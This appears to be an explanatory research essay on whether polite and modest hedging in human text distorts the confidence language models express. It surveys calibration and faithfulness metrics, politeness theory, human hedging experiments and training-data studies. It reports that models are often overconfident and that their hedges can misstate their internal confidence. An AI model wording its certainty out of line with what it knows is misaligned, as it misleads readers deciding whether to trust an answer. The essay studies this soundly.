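# Do politeness and modesty in human writing distort the confidence that language models express?

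## What would it mean for politeness to distort a model's stated confidence?

A language model is a program that produces text by predicting how a passage is likely to continue. Developers train it on human writing, which is full of epistemic markers, the words and phrases such as "perhaps" or "I'm certain" that show how sure a speaker is. People use words like "perhaps" to report doubt, but also to be tactful or modest about things they don't doubt. If a model has learned both uses, a reader can't easily tell which one it is using when it writes "perhaps" in an answer.

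In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) give three versions of an answer about the capital of Mauritania. "It's Nouakchott" is a plain statement with no marker of certainty. "I'm 100% certain it's Nouakchott" adds a strengthener, which raises the certainty expressed, and "I'm not sure, maybe it's Nouakchott" adds a weakener, or hedge, which lowers it. All three name the same city, but they give the reader different guidance about whether to check it.

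To see how people take that advice, Zhou and colleagues showed 25 participants hard questions about capital cities and only the opening words of a model's reply, then asked whether they would rely on the reply or look the answer up. Participants relied on strengthened replies nearly 90% of the time, and on plain ones nearly as often. When the reply had a weakener, about 90% chose to look the answer up. The sample is small, but the gap is very large. Readers therefore treat a plain statement much as they treat "I'm certain", rather than as neutral. A hedge gives them extra work, which is useful if the doubt is real but wasted if the "maybe" was only polite.

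### Where the wording comes from

Training happens in stages, and politeness could enter at any of them. In pretraining, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes it, developers feed a model massive amounts of data to produce a base model, which can continue a text but hasn't been trained as an assistant. Developers then train it further on examples of requests paired with good responses (instruction tuning). Many add preference training, or reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People judge the model's outputs, developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgments, and they then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

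Pretraining and preference training affect wording differently. Wagner and Abend (2025), in *Express Your Doubts*, point out that pretraining aims to match the whole distribution of human text, whereas a reward applies to a single output. A model trained only to maximize reward would do best by putting all its probability on the highest-scoring response, so developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the pretrained model. This suggests that a base model will hedge about as often as people do in similar passages. After preference training, how often it hedges should depend a good deal on whether the raters liked hedges.

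### Being right, internal confidence and stated confidence

A model's stated confidence is the certainty its text expresses, in words or as a number. It differs from accuracy, which is how often the model's answers match the facts, and from internal confidence, which is an estimate of the model's certainty based on its probabilities or on how consistently it repeats an answer. Politeness, if it does anything, changes how the model translates internal confidence into stated confidence.

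Measuring the confidence a model expresses in words requires converting those words into numbers. In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by asking the model for a score from 0 to 10. In *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024) keep the words and define an answer's decisiveness as the probability a reader would give to the claim from the response alone. They had another language model estimate this probability, and its estimates broadly agreed with survey data on how people read such phrases. The conversion is still rough, since "possible" can mean anything from 17% to 89%, according to *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025).

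Internal confidence takes more work. The most direct source is token probabilities. A token is a word or part of a word, and at each step the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. With a multiple-choice question one can simply compare the probabilities of the option letters. With a free answer, the probability of the whole string is a product:

$$p(s \mid x) = \prod_i p(s_i \mid s_{<i}, x)$$

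Here $x$ is the question, $s$ is the answer, $s_i$ is its $i$-th token and $s_{<i}$ is the sequence of tokens before $s_i$. Since no factor exceeds one, long answers tend to get low probabilities however certain the fact is. A polite preamble would also lower the probability without changing the claim. The model also splits its probability among phrasings, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" each get only a share, as if they were different answers.

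Repeating the question gets around much of this. Yona and colleagues (2024) take the model's answer $A$, sample $k = 20$ more answers to the same question, and count contradictions:

$$\text{conf}(A) = 1 - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathbf{1}[A \text{ contradicts } A_i]$$

The term in the sum is 1 when the sampled answer $A_i$ contradicts $A$ and 0 otherwise, so three contradictions in twenty samples give a confidence of 0.85. "I think he was born in 1961" counts as agreeing with "1961", so the hedge doesn't affect the estimate of the model's internal confidence. If a polite "I think" lowered both this estimate and the stated confidence, we would not see the gap between them.

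A close relative is semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, introduced to measure how widely a model's answers spread over different meanings. They sample a set of answers, put two answers in the same cluster when each implies the other, add up the probabilities within each cluster $c$, and compute

$$SE(x) = -\sum_c p(c \mid x)\,\log p(c \mid x)$$

Suppose a model asked for the capital of France answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. Treated as three separate answers, these have an entropy of 0.94. Merging the two that mean Paris gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, with an entropy of 0.33. Lower entropy means higher confidence, so the model is much surer of its answer than we would conclude from the unmerged strings. Because entropy isn't a probability, we can test whether it correlates with stated confidence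 but can't measure how far apart the two are.

None of these estimates is definitive. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, note that their method misses consistent errors. If a model has learned a popular misconception and repeats it in every sample, the method will rate it as highly confident. Wagner and Abend raise the more fundamental objection that token probabilities reflect what people write, which is not always what is true. They cite work in which language models tended to describe bananas as green. They also ask whether an answer like "probably heads" belongs with "heads" or elsewhere when researchers sort answers by meaning. A researcher studying hedging has to settle that question before measuring anything.

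### Calibration and faithfulness

Calibration is the match between confidence and the share of answers that are correct. Of all the answers given at 70% confidence, 70% should be right. One can ask this of internal or of stated confidence, and Mielke, Szlam and colleagues (2022), in *Reducing Conversational Agents' Overconfidence Through Linguistic Calibration*, used the term "linguistic calibration" when the confidence is in the wording. The usual summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE, in the form that *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) sets out. One sorts $n$ answers into $M$ bins by confidence and takes a weighted average of the gaps:

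$$ECE = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $B_m$ is the set of answers in bin $m$, $|B_m|$ is the number of answers in that bin, $\text{acc}$ is the share that are correct, and $\text{conf}$ is their average confidence. A perfectly calibrated model scores 0.

Suppose a model gives 50 answers at a confidence of 0.9, of which 40 are correct, and 50 answers at 0.6, of which 45 are correct. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.1 in the first group (0.9 against 0.8) and 0.3 in the second (0.6 against 0.9). Each group is half the total, so the ECE is 0.05 + 0.15 = 0.20. Because the formula takes absolute values, the ECE doesn't show that the model was overconfident in the first group and underconfident in the second. That direction matters for a hypothesis about politeness, which ought to push confidence down. The ECE also doesn't show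 that the ranking is backwards, with the hedged answers right more often than the confident ones.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does measure ranking. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. In the example, AUROC is about 0.40, which is worse than guessing.

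Faithfulness leaves correctness out. It is the match between stated and internal confidence, and for an answer with a single claim Yona and colleagues (2024) define it as

$$\text{faithfulness} = 1 - |\text{dec}(A) - \text{conf}(A)|$$

where $\text{dec}(A)$ is the decisiveness of the wording. With several claims one averages the gaps. If 19 of 20 repeats agree with an answer, and the model words it with a "maybe" that readers take as 0.4, faithfulness is 1 − 0.55 = 0.45. A model with an internal confidence of 0.4 whose flat assertion reads as 0.95 gets the same 0.45. The score penalises unnecessary hedging and missing hedging equally, so here too one has to look at the direction of the gap separately.

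A model can meet one of the two standards, faithfulness and calibration, while failing the other. A model that repeats a misconception in every sample, and asserts it without qualification, is faithful but badly calibrated. Suppose instead that a model has an internal confidence of 0.95 on a set of questions where it is right only 70% of the time, and that habits of courtesy lower its stated confidence to 0.7. The hedging happens to cancel the model's overconfidence, so its stated confidence is calibrated on those questions, and a calibration test alone would not reveal that the hedges misreport its internal confidence. Faithfulness is therefore the better test of whether politeness distorts stated confidence, although calibration matters more to a reader who only wants to know whether to trust the answer.

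Training also changes a model's internal confidence. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, grouped sampled answers by meaning and took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. Base models answering directly were well calibrated by this measure, but instruction tuning with reinforcement learning systematically broke the calibration. So if a tuned model's answers become more assertive, the wording may have changed, the underlying probabilities may have changed, or both, and one has to compare the wording with the probabilities of that same tuned model.

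### Two ways to distort

The hypothesis is that models learn from human writing and human ratings to use hedges for tact, modesty or deference, and that this makes their stated confidence differ from their internal confidence in ways that depend on the social setting rather than on their doubt. Researchers can test part of this directly by holding internal confidence fixed, changing something social about the exchange, and checking whether stated confidence changes. Showing that the habit came from polite human text requires further evidence from the training data. An unfaithful hedge is not enough evidence by itself, because hedges can be wrong for reasons unrelated to politeness. For example, developers teach a model false doubt when they fine-tune it to output "I don't know" for a fact it holds (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026, *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*).

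Politeness could lower a model's stated confidence, so that every answer sounds less certain than the internal estimate warrants. It could also make stated confidence less informative, if the model hedges whether or not it has any doubt. In an invented case that illustrates the difference, a model answers 100 questions, 50 with an internal confidence of 0.9 and 50 with 0.5, and is right on 90% of the first group and 50% of the second.

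| Stated confidence | When internal is 0.9 | When internal is 0.5 | ECE | AUROC | Mean faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches internal | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.74 | 1.0 |
| Level shifted down | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.20 | 0.74 | 0.8 |
| Information removed | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.8 |

A reader who knew that the shifted model understates its confidence by 0.2 could add the 0.2 back and lose no information. No such correction exists for the model that hedges every answer equally, even though its ECE is zero. Yona and colleagues (2026) make the same point with a model that assigns 0.6 to every answer and is right 60% of the time. That model is calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a reader tell which answers are more likely to be right.

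Faithfulness scores can miss this as well. To compare models fairly, Yona and colleagues (2024) average faithfulness evenly over all levels of internal confidence, so a model that answers everything decisively scores 0.5. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) treats 0.5 as the baseline for any model whose decisiveness is unrelated to its confidence. But a model that worded every answer with a decisiveness of 0.5 would score 0.75, because its average distance from its internal confidence would be only 0.25. Blanket hedging can therefore score higher than blanket certainty while being no more informative to the reader, so it is worth also checking a ranking measure such as AUROC.

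All of this assumes that models hedge more than they should. Yet most studies find them overconfident, which is puzzling if models learn modesty from human text. *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) tested five models and found that 75.3% of their wrong answers carried no hedge.

The premise that language models inherit modesty from human writing may be wrong. Yona and colleagues (2026) describe the internet text used to train base models as authoritative, and the models as rarely expressing doubt. If that description is right, the text contained little modesty to inherit. Alternatively, base models may inherit modesty and then lose it during preference training. A model could also be overconfident on average but still hedge out of courtesy in some situations, such as when it corrects a user's mistake. An average over trivia questions would not show this hedging.

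## When do people hedge out of politeness rather than doubt?

People are more likely to hedge out of courtesy in some situations, such as when they correct a mistake or bring bad news. The best-known attempt to predict these situations is the politeness theory that the linguists Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson published in 1978 and reissued in 1987. They based it on face, a person's public self-image, which everyone in a conversation has some interest in protecting. Face includes both the wish to be liked and approved of (positive face) and the wish to act without interference (negative face).

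A face-threatening act goes against one of these wishes. "You've got the date wrong" threatens the listener's positive face because it implies a lack of competence, and "Send me the report tonight" threatens negative face. Speakers can lose face too, since someone who makes a firm prediction and turns out to be wrong looks foolish. A speaker can soften a face-threatening act by adding friendliness (positive politeness), showing reluctance to impose (negative politeness) or only hinting at the point. Hedges usually count as negative politeness. "You may have got the date wrong," for example, leaves the listener free to disagree.

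Brown and Levinson proposed that people soften an act more when it carries more weight:

$$W_x = D(S,H) + P(H,S) + R_x$$

Here $W_x$ is the weight of the act $x$, $D$ is the social distance between speaker $S$ and hearer $H$, $P$ is the power that the hearer has over the speaker, and $R_x$ is how much the act imposes. In an example from *Face Management and Negative Strengthening*, calling someone's publication list "not rich" is a weightier act when a student intern says it to the head of department than when the head says it to the intern. The formula has no term for how sure the speaker is, so an intern who has counted the publications has as much reason to write "perhaps a little short" as one who is guessing.

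The formula is more useful as a list of what affects politeness than as a way to calculate it. Holtgraves and Bonnefon (2017), in *Experimental Approaches to Linguistic (Im)politeness*, review the experiments and find consistent evidence that imposition matters and good evidence that power does. For distance, some researchers found that people are more polite to strangers and others found the opposite, perhaps because the researchers confused knowing someone with liking them. The effects of the three factors also don't simply add up, since someone who asks an enormous favour will be polite to almost anybody.

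Geoffrey Leech, another linguist, added a modesty maxim in 1983, which holds that speakers should minimize praise of themselves and maximize criticism of themselves. Saying "I'm certain" is a mild form of self-praise, particularly to a listener who didn't know the answer, and adding "I could be wrong, but" softens it. The maxim governs only what people express, so someone can follow it and still privately think they are right.

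Politeness gives speakers a reason other than doubt to choose a weak word, which is a problem for the account of conversation that the philosopher Paul Grice gave in 1975. Grice described speakers as cooperating, so that listeners can expect them to say what they believe, say enough, and say it clearly. If so, a speaker who says "possible" when "certain" was available presumably isn't certain. But a polite speaker may be certain and still say "possible". *Polite Speech Emerges From Competing Social Goals* explains politeness as a trade-off between competing goals, and describes polite speech as typically inefficient and underinformative, and sometimes false.

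Still, polite hedging works only because people also hedge when they are unsure. "Possibly" softens bad news because it usually signals doubt, and if people used it only to be tactful, it would soon stop softening anything. So we should expect to find both uses, and the practical question is how common each one is.

### What listeners make of "possibly"

Bonnefon and Villejoubert (2006), in *Tactful or Doubtful?*, asked French adults to imagine their family doctor telling them that they would "possibly" suffer from insomnia soon, and then to imagine the same about deafness (half did so in reverse order). The conditions were about equally common in France, at around 4%, but deafness is worse news. Participants rated how well each of ten probabilities, from 10% to 100%, matched what the doctor believed, and the researchers took the best-fitting value as each person's reading of "possibly".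 Participants then said whether the doctor had chosen the word out of uncertainty or tact. The final sample was 810 people, after the researchers excluded 131 who thought insomnia was worse news and 16 who didn't say which was worse.

| Condition | Share who heard tact | Reading if they heard doubt | Reading if they heard tact | Reading overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insomnia | 17.4% | 57% | 71% | 59% |
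| Deafness | 60% | 55% | 74% | 67% |

On average, people took "possibly" to mean a higher probability before deafness, the graver condition, than before insomnia. The gap arose because more people interpreted the word as tact for deafness. People who interpreted it as doubt gave nearly the same probability for both conditions, as did people who interpreted it as tact. If only 17.4% had interpreted it as tact for deafness, the average would have been about 58%, and the gap would have disappeared. The 295 people who interpreted it as doubt both times gave 57% for insomnia and 56% for deafness.

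Another possible explanation is that some participants may have judged deafness likely because the thought worried them, and then attributed the doctor's mild wording to tact. The experiment can't rule this out, because participants gave their view of the doctor's motive last and the researchers didn't vary that motive.

It also concerns only what listeners suspect. Bonnefon and Villejoubert cite a count of what speakers do. Youmans (2001) found 787 probability terms per 20,000 words of American English and judged that 39% of them served to manage face rather than to express likelihood. The 39% figure depends on an analyst deciding what each speaker meant, which is the same problem that listeners have.

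### Do speakers say less than they believe?

Researchers can avoid that problem by telling speakers what to believe. Juanchich and Sirota (2013), in *Do people really say it is "likely" when they believe it is only "possible"?*, asked 84 Americans to suppose there was a 50% chance that a friend's car would break down, or that a friend's shares would lose their value. Participants described the chance by choosing from seven expressions, ranging from "a very small probability" to "quite probable". Each person answered under separate instructions to be informative, to avoid blame and to soften the news. On average, they chose expressions 0.41 of a step lower when avoiding blame, and 0.77 of a step lower when softening the news, than when being informative.

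A second experiment gave each of 157 people only one instruction, which made it harder for them to guess what the researchers were testing. People told to be tactful still chose nearly a step lower, but the effect of telling people to avoid blame was no longer statistically significant.

The third experiment suggests that politeness does not always weaken what people say. In it, 182 participants told a new neighbour how likely a house in their own city was to be burgled if left empty for a few weeks, and how likely the neighbour was to find a good used car there for under $500. Tactful speakers gave a lower probability of burglary than informative speakers did, but a higher probability of finding the car. The interaction was only just significant, so I would not rely on its size, but the direction makes sense because tact moves a stated probability towards what the listener would like to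 hear.

Those participants were following instructions. Sirota and Juanchich (2015), in *A direct and comprehensive test of two postulates of politeness theory*, studied what people do unprompted. They gave 132 Americans the same stories about a car and shares, again with a 50% chance, and asked only afterwards why they had chosen their words. The most common reason was wanting to convey the probability they had in mind, but about 42% of the answers named tact or caution. A few people had deliberately exaggerated the risk so that their friend would take precautions.

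Across both stories, 39% of the tactful answers used an expression below "evenly probable", against 10% of the informative ones. By the percentages participants assigned to the expressions, informative speakers conveyed an average risk of about 57%, tactful speakers about 51% and cautious speakers about 46%. The tactful speakers therefore came closest on average to the 50% they were supposed to believe, and understated the risk only in comparison with the informative speakers, who overstated it.

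The tactful answers erred in both directions, some expressing a higher probability than people believed and some a lower one. Only 29% of them were "evenly probable", the expression that fitted the belief, compared with 56% of the informative answers. In this study, tact made people's words less accurate more than it consistently lowered the probability they expressed. People reported their own motives, though, and some may have called a careless choice tactful afterwards.

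Another weakness of having participants choose from a list is that they can be tactful only by changing the probability. Holtgraves and Perdew (2016) let people use their own words. Clelland's doctoral thesis describes one of their experiments, in which participants told someone that a car might need a new battery or, much worse, a new transmission. Whether the chance was 20%, 50% or 80%, their wording conveyed a lower probability for the transmission than for the battery.

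Holtgraves and Perdew asked participants to explain that a friend was failing at university because of too much drinking and partying, either to the friend or to somebody else. They expected more hedges when the friend was listening, but found few hedges of any kind. Instead, people were more indirect with the friend, and a second group of participants took the more indirect messages to express a lower probability.

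Clelland and Haigh (2023), in *Politeness and the communication of uncertainty when breaking bad news*, studied a more formal setting where hedges should come naturally. They had 200 people write a letter as a medical specialist, giving a serious diagnosis either to the patient or to the patient's family doctor. Half the scenarios described the specialist as certain and half as uncertain. Independent coders counted the hedges and the phrases, such as "unfortunately" and "I'm sorry", that warn of or acknowledge bad news.

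Doubt had a large effect on hedging, with an average of 5.58 hedges in uncertain letters and 2.97 in certain ones. Writing to the patient rather than the family doctor had a small effect that was not statistically significant (p = 0.08) and may only reflect length, since letters to the patient were about a quarter longer. Courtesy appeared in the apologies, which averaged 1.24 per letter to the patient and 0.43 per letter to the family doctor.

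When people could choose their own words, they expressed doubt with hedges and sympathy with "I'm sorry", which is the best evidence against the view that people hedge mostly out of politeness. The experiments with fixed lists probably overstate how often people use probability words to be tactful. Yet writers who were certain of the diagnosis still hedged about three times per letter. Some of those hedges may have been about the treatment or the future, and the writers may have included others because they thought specialists write that way.

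### Rank, reputation and academic habit

Ulmer and colleagues state that speakers hedge more towards someone of higher status, such as a manager or a teacher, and cite several of the experiments described above. But those experiments varied the gravity of the news, the speaker's motive or the audience, and none compared a superior with a peer. The direct evidence on rank is mostly about politeness in general. Clelland reports that established, high-reputation users of Wikipedia and of the question site Stack Exchange are less polite to other users. Listeners also infer a speaker's power from politeness. Holtgraves and Bonnefon describe a study in which both Americans and Koreans thought a speaker more powerful for saying "Would you get the mail?" than "Could you get the mail?"

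Rank doesn't always have this effect. In 124 recorded conversations between partners of unequal status working on a problem, the lower-status partners were no more polite. When people do defer, it can be dangerous. Clelland retells the case of a co-pilot who thought there was too much ice on the wings and hinted at it several times ("let's check those wing tops again") but never told the captain that the plane was unsafe. The plane crashed shortly after take-off.

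Concern for their own reputation can lead speakers to add polite hedges or to leave out honest ones. A hedge offers some protection if the speaker turns out to be wrong. Ulmer and colleagues cite research in which confident speakers persuaded people at first but lost credibility once they proved inaccurate. But experts can lose face by admitting doubt. Clelland describes a study in which more than 300 patients watched recorded consultations and had less confidence in doctors who expressed uncertainty.

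Hedging has become a convention in academic writing. Ken Hyland, who studied biology research articles in the 1990s, distinguished hedges that make a claim more accurate, protect the writer, or show respect for readers who may disagree. A phrase like "these results suggest" can do all three. *Bridging corpus diagnostics and EAP pedagogy* explains that scientists hedge because scientific knowledge is provisional, so stating a new finding as absolute truth looks unscientific, and because contradicting an established theory could make its supporters lose face.

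Teigen (2022) notes in *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* that even uncertainty researchers who advise against vague probability words tend to use them when drawing their own "tentative" conclusions. When nearly every author hedges, a "may" is weak evidence of how much its author doubts the result.

### How much a hedge reveals

Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a cause once one has seen its effect, makes this precise. Suppose that speakers are in doubt 30% of the time and that doubtful speakers hedge 80% of the time. Sure speakers hedge 20% of the time when they talk to a peer and 70% of the time when they talk to a superior. These numbers are invented. For a peer who hears a hedge,

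$$P(\text{doubt} \mid \text{hedge}) = \frac{0.8 \times 0.3}{0.8 \times 0.3 + 0.2 \times 0.7} = \frac{0.24}{0.38} \approx 0.63$$

For a superior, 0.7 replaces 0.2 in the denominator, which gives 0.24/0.73, or about 0.33. The same calculation works for an unhedged statement.

| Listener | Doubt before hearing anything | Doubt after a hedge | Doubt after no hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer | 0.30 | 0.63 | 0.10 |
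| Superior | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.22 |

A superior learns almost nothing from a hedge, although a peer learns a lot from one. Plain statements are also less informative to a superior, who should still suspect doubt behind them about twice as often as a peer should. Doubtful speakers might also hedge more to a superior, but even if they always hedged, the superior's figure would only rise to 0.38.

A listener who doesn't know whom the speaker was addressing is even worse off. If half of the statements were meant for peers and half for superiors, the overall probability that a hedge reflects doubt would be 0.43, which is too low for statements to peers and too high for statements to superiors.

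The jump from 20% to 70% is much larger than anything in Clelland and Haigh's letters, where the audience barely affected hedging. The example therefore shows what strong deference would do, not what is typical. The calculation also assumes that listeners know how often sure speakers hedge, and they may not. Sirota and Juanchich point out that speakers mostly reported wanting to inform, whereas listeners in earlier research mostly thought that speakers were covering themselves. Sirota and Juanchich (2012), in *To what extent do politeness expectations shape risk perception?*, found that people can also interpret a numerical probability as polite understatement.

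### Modest speech and modest belief

How often people hedge when they are sure may also depend on where they grew up. Linguists have described Japanese as having many weakeners. Speakers often end a statement with *to omou* ("I think") or *kamo shirenai* ("it may be"), even when they have no real doubt about it. Linguists have described German and Mandarin as using more strengtheners and fewer hedges. Juliane House's comparisons of German and English speakers found the Germans more direct, and Hu and Cao (2011) found fewer hedges in the abstracts of Chinese-language applied linguistics journals than in those of English-language ones. However, evidence from one genre can't establish how a whole language community talks, and a low rate of hedges doesn't imply a high rate of strengtheners.

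Brown and Levinson presented their theory as universal, but scholars of Japanese were among its main critics. In the late 1980s, Yoshiko Matsumoto and Sachiko Ide argued that Japanese speakers choose polite forms largely to acknowledge their place in a group, and that the theory wrongly assumes individuals are guarding their own freedom of action. Holtgraves and Bonnefon discuss a related proposal by Marina Terkourafi that people come to associate each kind of situation with expected wording. On that view, a speaker may hedge simply because hedging is expected in that situation, without considering anyone's face.

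Defenders of the theory can point to the effects of power, which researchers have replicated in both the United States and Korea. They can also reply that the same factors matter in every culture, and that cultures differ only in how much an act imposes or how much power a rank confers. This reply is reasonable, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because almost any difference between two countries could be explained that way. The dispute matters less for interpreting hedges, because when speakers are sure of a claim, their hedges are equally poor evidence of doubt whether they come from calculation or habit.

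If people who speak modestly also think modestly of themselves, their hedges are honest and a listener should take them at face value. Toshio Yamagishi and colleagues tested whether they do in *Modesty in Self-Presentation* (2012). Japanese and American students took a test of cognitive ability and then judged whether they had scored above or below their school's average. Some received a fixed fee, and others earned a bonus if they judged correctly. The Japanese students tended to place themselves below average when the fee was fixed, but above average when they could earn the bonus. The Americans showed no such reversal.

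The researchers concluded that the Japanese students answered modestly by default, because it was safe when they had no particular reason to do otherwise. This suggests that people can speak modestly even when they are quite confident. But the students were rating their own ability, and people may be less modest about facts than about themselves.

Studies using factual questions also give little support to the idea that people with reserved manners hold cautious beliefs. From the late 1980s onwards, Frank Yates and colleagues asked people in several countries to choose between two answers to a general-knowledge question and give the probability, from 50% to 100%, that they had chosen correctly. Chinese participants were generally more overconfident than Americans, meaning that their stated probabilities exceeded their share of correct answers by a wider margin. Japanese participants were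 not, although outsiders often describe Chinese and Japanese societies as equally modest.

This kind of overconfidence depends on accuracy as well as confidence, so a group can score worse just because it found the questions harder. People also stated these probabilities themselves, so national habits of answering could have shaped them. Yamagishi's bonus addresses the problem of answering habits because it gives people a reason to report what they actually believe.

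## Do models learn hedging habits from the text they are trained on?

Pretraining raises the probability that a base model gives to each token a writer actually used. Over a whole corpus, it minimizes the loss

$$L = -\sum_t \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

where $x_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $x_{<t}$ is the text before it. The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often writers continue that kind of passage in each way. If writers put "perhaps" at a certain point 5% of the time, an ideal base model gives "perhaps" a probability of 5% there.

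Writers' overall rate of hedging in a context $c$, which the model learns to match, is

$$P(\text{hedge} \mid c) = P(\text{doubt} \mid c)\,P(\text{hedge} \mid \text{doubt}, c) + P(\text{sure} \mid c)\,P(\text{hedge} \mid \text{sure}, c)$$

The doubt in this formula is the writers' own, and the second term includes the hedges they used to be polite. In the invented example of peers and superiors, speakers were in doubt equally often with both groups, but they hedged 38% of their statements to peers and 73% of their statements to superiors. A model trained on those statements would hedge almost twice as often to a superior as to a peer, whatever its internal confidence.

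The same mechanism can lead a model to leave out hedges that a reader needs. A biographer who writes "She was born in" usually knows the year, so the next word is a year and not "perhaps". A base model with no information about the woman will still predict a year, with its probability spread thinly over many years. If it produces "1874", the reader gets a plain statement and can't see the spread.

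A base model's hedges could still correlate with low internal confidence, even if neither causes the other. Writers are often unsure about obscure subjects, and a corpus contains little text about them, so the model's predictions about them will be less certain too. This makes the hypothesis harder to test, because a model may hedge more on hard questions without reporting its own doubt.

### Certainty in questions and doubt in answers

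In *Navigating the Grey Area*, Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto (2023) made an early attempt to connect a model's behaviour to the epistemic markers in its training text. They added 50 different markers to trivia questions, so that a model had to complete text such as "What is the capital of France? I think it's". They mainly tested GPT-3, which is now very old.

Accuracy was higher after hedges than after confident phrases, averaging 47% and 40% respectively. Much of the gap came from phrases like "We realize it's", which take the truth of the answer for granted. On one set of questions, GPT-3 was right 42% of the time after "I'm certain it's" and 56% of the time after "I would need to double check but maybe it's". GPT-4 had a smaller gap in the same direction, with 82% accuracy after hedges and 79% after confident phrases such as "I'm certain".

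To explain this, Zhou and colleagues searched the Pile, a public pretraining corpus, and counted markers in its posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. The last two rows below exclude the most common phrase of each kind.

| Phrases counted | Per million words in questions | Per million words in answers |
|---|---|---|
| Weakeners | 222 | 436 |
| Strengtheners | 280 | 104 |
| Weakeners without "I think" | 60 | 134 |
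| Strengtheners without "I know" | 34 | 35 |

Overall, strengtheners are more common in questions and weakeners in answers, which suggests that people sound more certain when asking for help than when giving it. A model trained on such posts might learn to associate "I'm sure it's" with confused questioners, and so be less likely to follow it with the right answer. However, "I know" accounts for nearly all of the difference in strengtheners, and people asking questions may well use it about things other than the answer ("I know this is basic, but"). Without it, strengtheners are about equally common in questions and answers. The finding about weakeners is more robust, since answers still contain about twice as many when "I think" is left out.

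Some of those weakeners are polite. The researchers read a sample of posts and found 25 cases of "I think" in answers that politely gave an instruction or a correction, such as "I think you meant to write...". Someone who writes that can usually see the mistake clearly. So pretraining text does contain polite hedging, in the kind of passage from which a model would learn how to answer questions.

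People often don't use numbers literally either. In a sample of 100 posts containing "100%", 44 negated it, as in "I'm not 100% sure", and only three expressed complete certainty. This may be why GPT-3 usually gave the correct answer a lower probability when a prompt expressed 100% confidence than when it expressed 90%.

The main weakness of this study for this question is that the researchers supplied the markers themselves. They showed that a marker in the prompt changes the answer, but not that a model produces polite hedges on its own. They also inferred the link to Stack Exchange from the pattern of counts, without changing any training data.

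A newer experiment suggests that models do learn part of what hedges mean. In *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing*, Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik (2026) inserted "possibly" or "certainly" into factual statements, as in "Balach Marri certainly died in Afghanistan", and compared the probability that models gave the true statement with the probabilities they gave versions naming the wrong place. Adding "possibly" tended to reduce the models' overconfidence. The effects of "certainly" were mixed, and in two instruction-tuned models it also reduced overconfidence, when it should have done the opposite. Larger models responded to expressions of doubt more appropriately than smaller ones. This counts against the view that models treat hedges only as politeness, although here too the researchers chose which word to insert.

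### Comparing models' markers with those in text

If models copy the habits of their training text, markers common in that text should also be common in their answers. Ulmer and colleagues counted markers in news articles, scientific papers, Reddit comments and old books, and found that the mix differed by genre, as did the mix of percentages. The figure 100% was unusually frequent in news articles, where people are quoted declaring absolute certainty, while 50% was much more frequent in books and Reddit comments than in scientific papers.

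They then ranked the most common markers by frequency in each corpus and in the answers of six commercial models, and compared the rankings using Kendall's tau. This statistic is the share of marker pairs that two rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. It ranged from 0.33 to 0.53, so the rankings agreed on roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of pairs, ignoring ties. For percentages, the correlation was weaker, at 0.06 to 0.47.

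Ulmer and colleagues point out that they don't know whether these corpora were in the models' training data. A bigger problem is that almost any two collections of English would correlate to some extent, because "probably" is a more common word than "presumably" nearly everywhere. The models had also been instruction-tuned on data with its own mix of markers. A more informative test would be to have a model write both a news report and a novel, and check whether its markers in each match that genre better than the other.

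A few models have public training data, so researchers can look for the sources of a particular answer. Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, did this mainly with the open OLMo models. They asked each model a question, then asked how likely its answer was to be correct. For each answer, they retrieved ten training texts that shared words with the question and answer, and ten that shared words with the request for a probability and the number the model gave.

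To estimate how much a training text $d$ influenced the stated confidence, they compared two gradients. A gradient is the direction in which training on some text would push the model's parameters:

$$\psi(d) = \frac{\nabla \ell(d) \cdot \nabla \ell(z)}{\lVert \nabla \ell(d) \rVert \, \lVert \nabla \ell(z) \rVert}$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss and $z$ is the whole exchange, including the stated confidence. A score near 1 means that training on $d$ would push the model in nearly the same direction as training on the exchange. Xia and colleagues compared every text about the topic with every text about confidence and divided the number of times the topic text scored higher by the number of times it scored lower.

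The ratio was 1.42 for a model with 7 billion parameters and 0.78 for one with 13 billion from the same generation, which means texts about the topic had more influence in about 59% of comparisons for the smaller model and 44% for the larger one. An older 7-billion-parameter model scored 1.16. General talk about confidence seems to have shaped the stated number more than text about the topic did only in the 13-billion-parameter model. Later training generally didn't move a model's ratio from one side of 1 to the other, which suggests that pretraining affected the ratio more.

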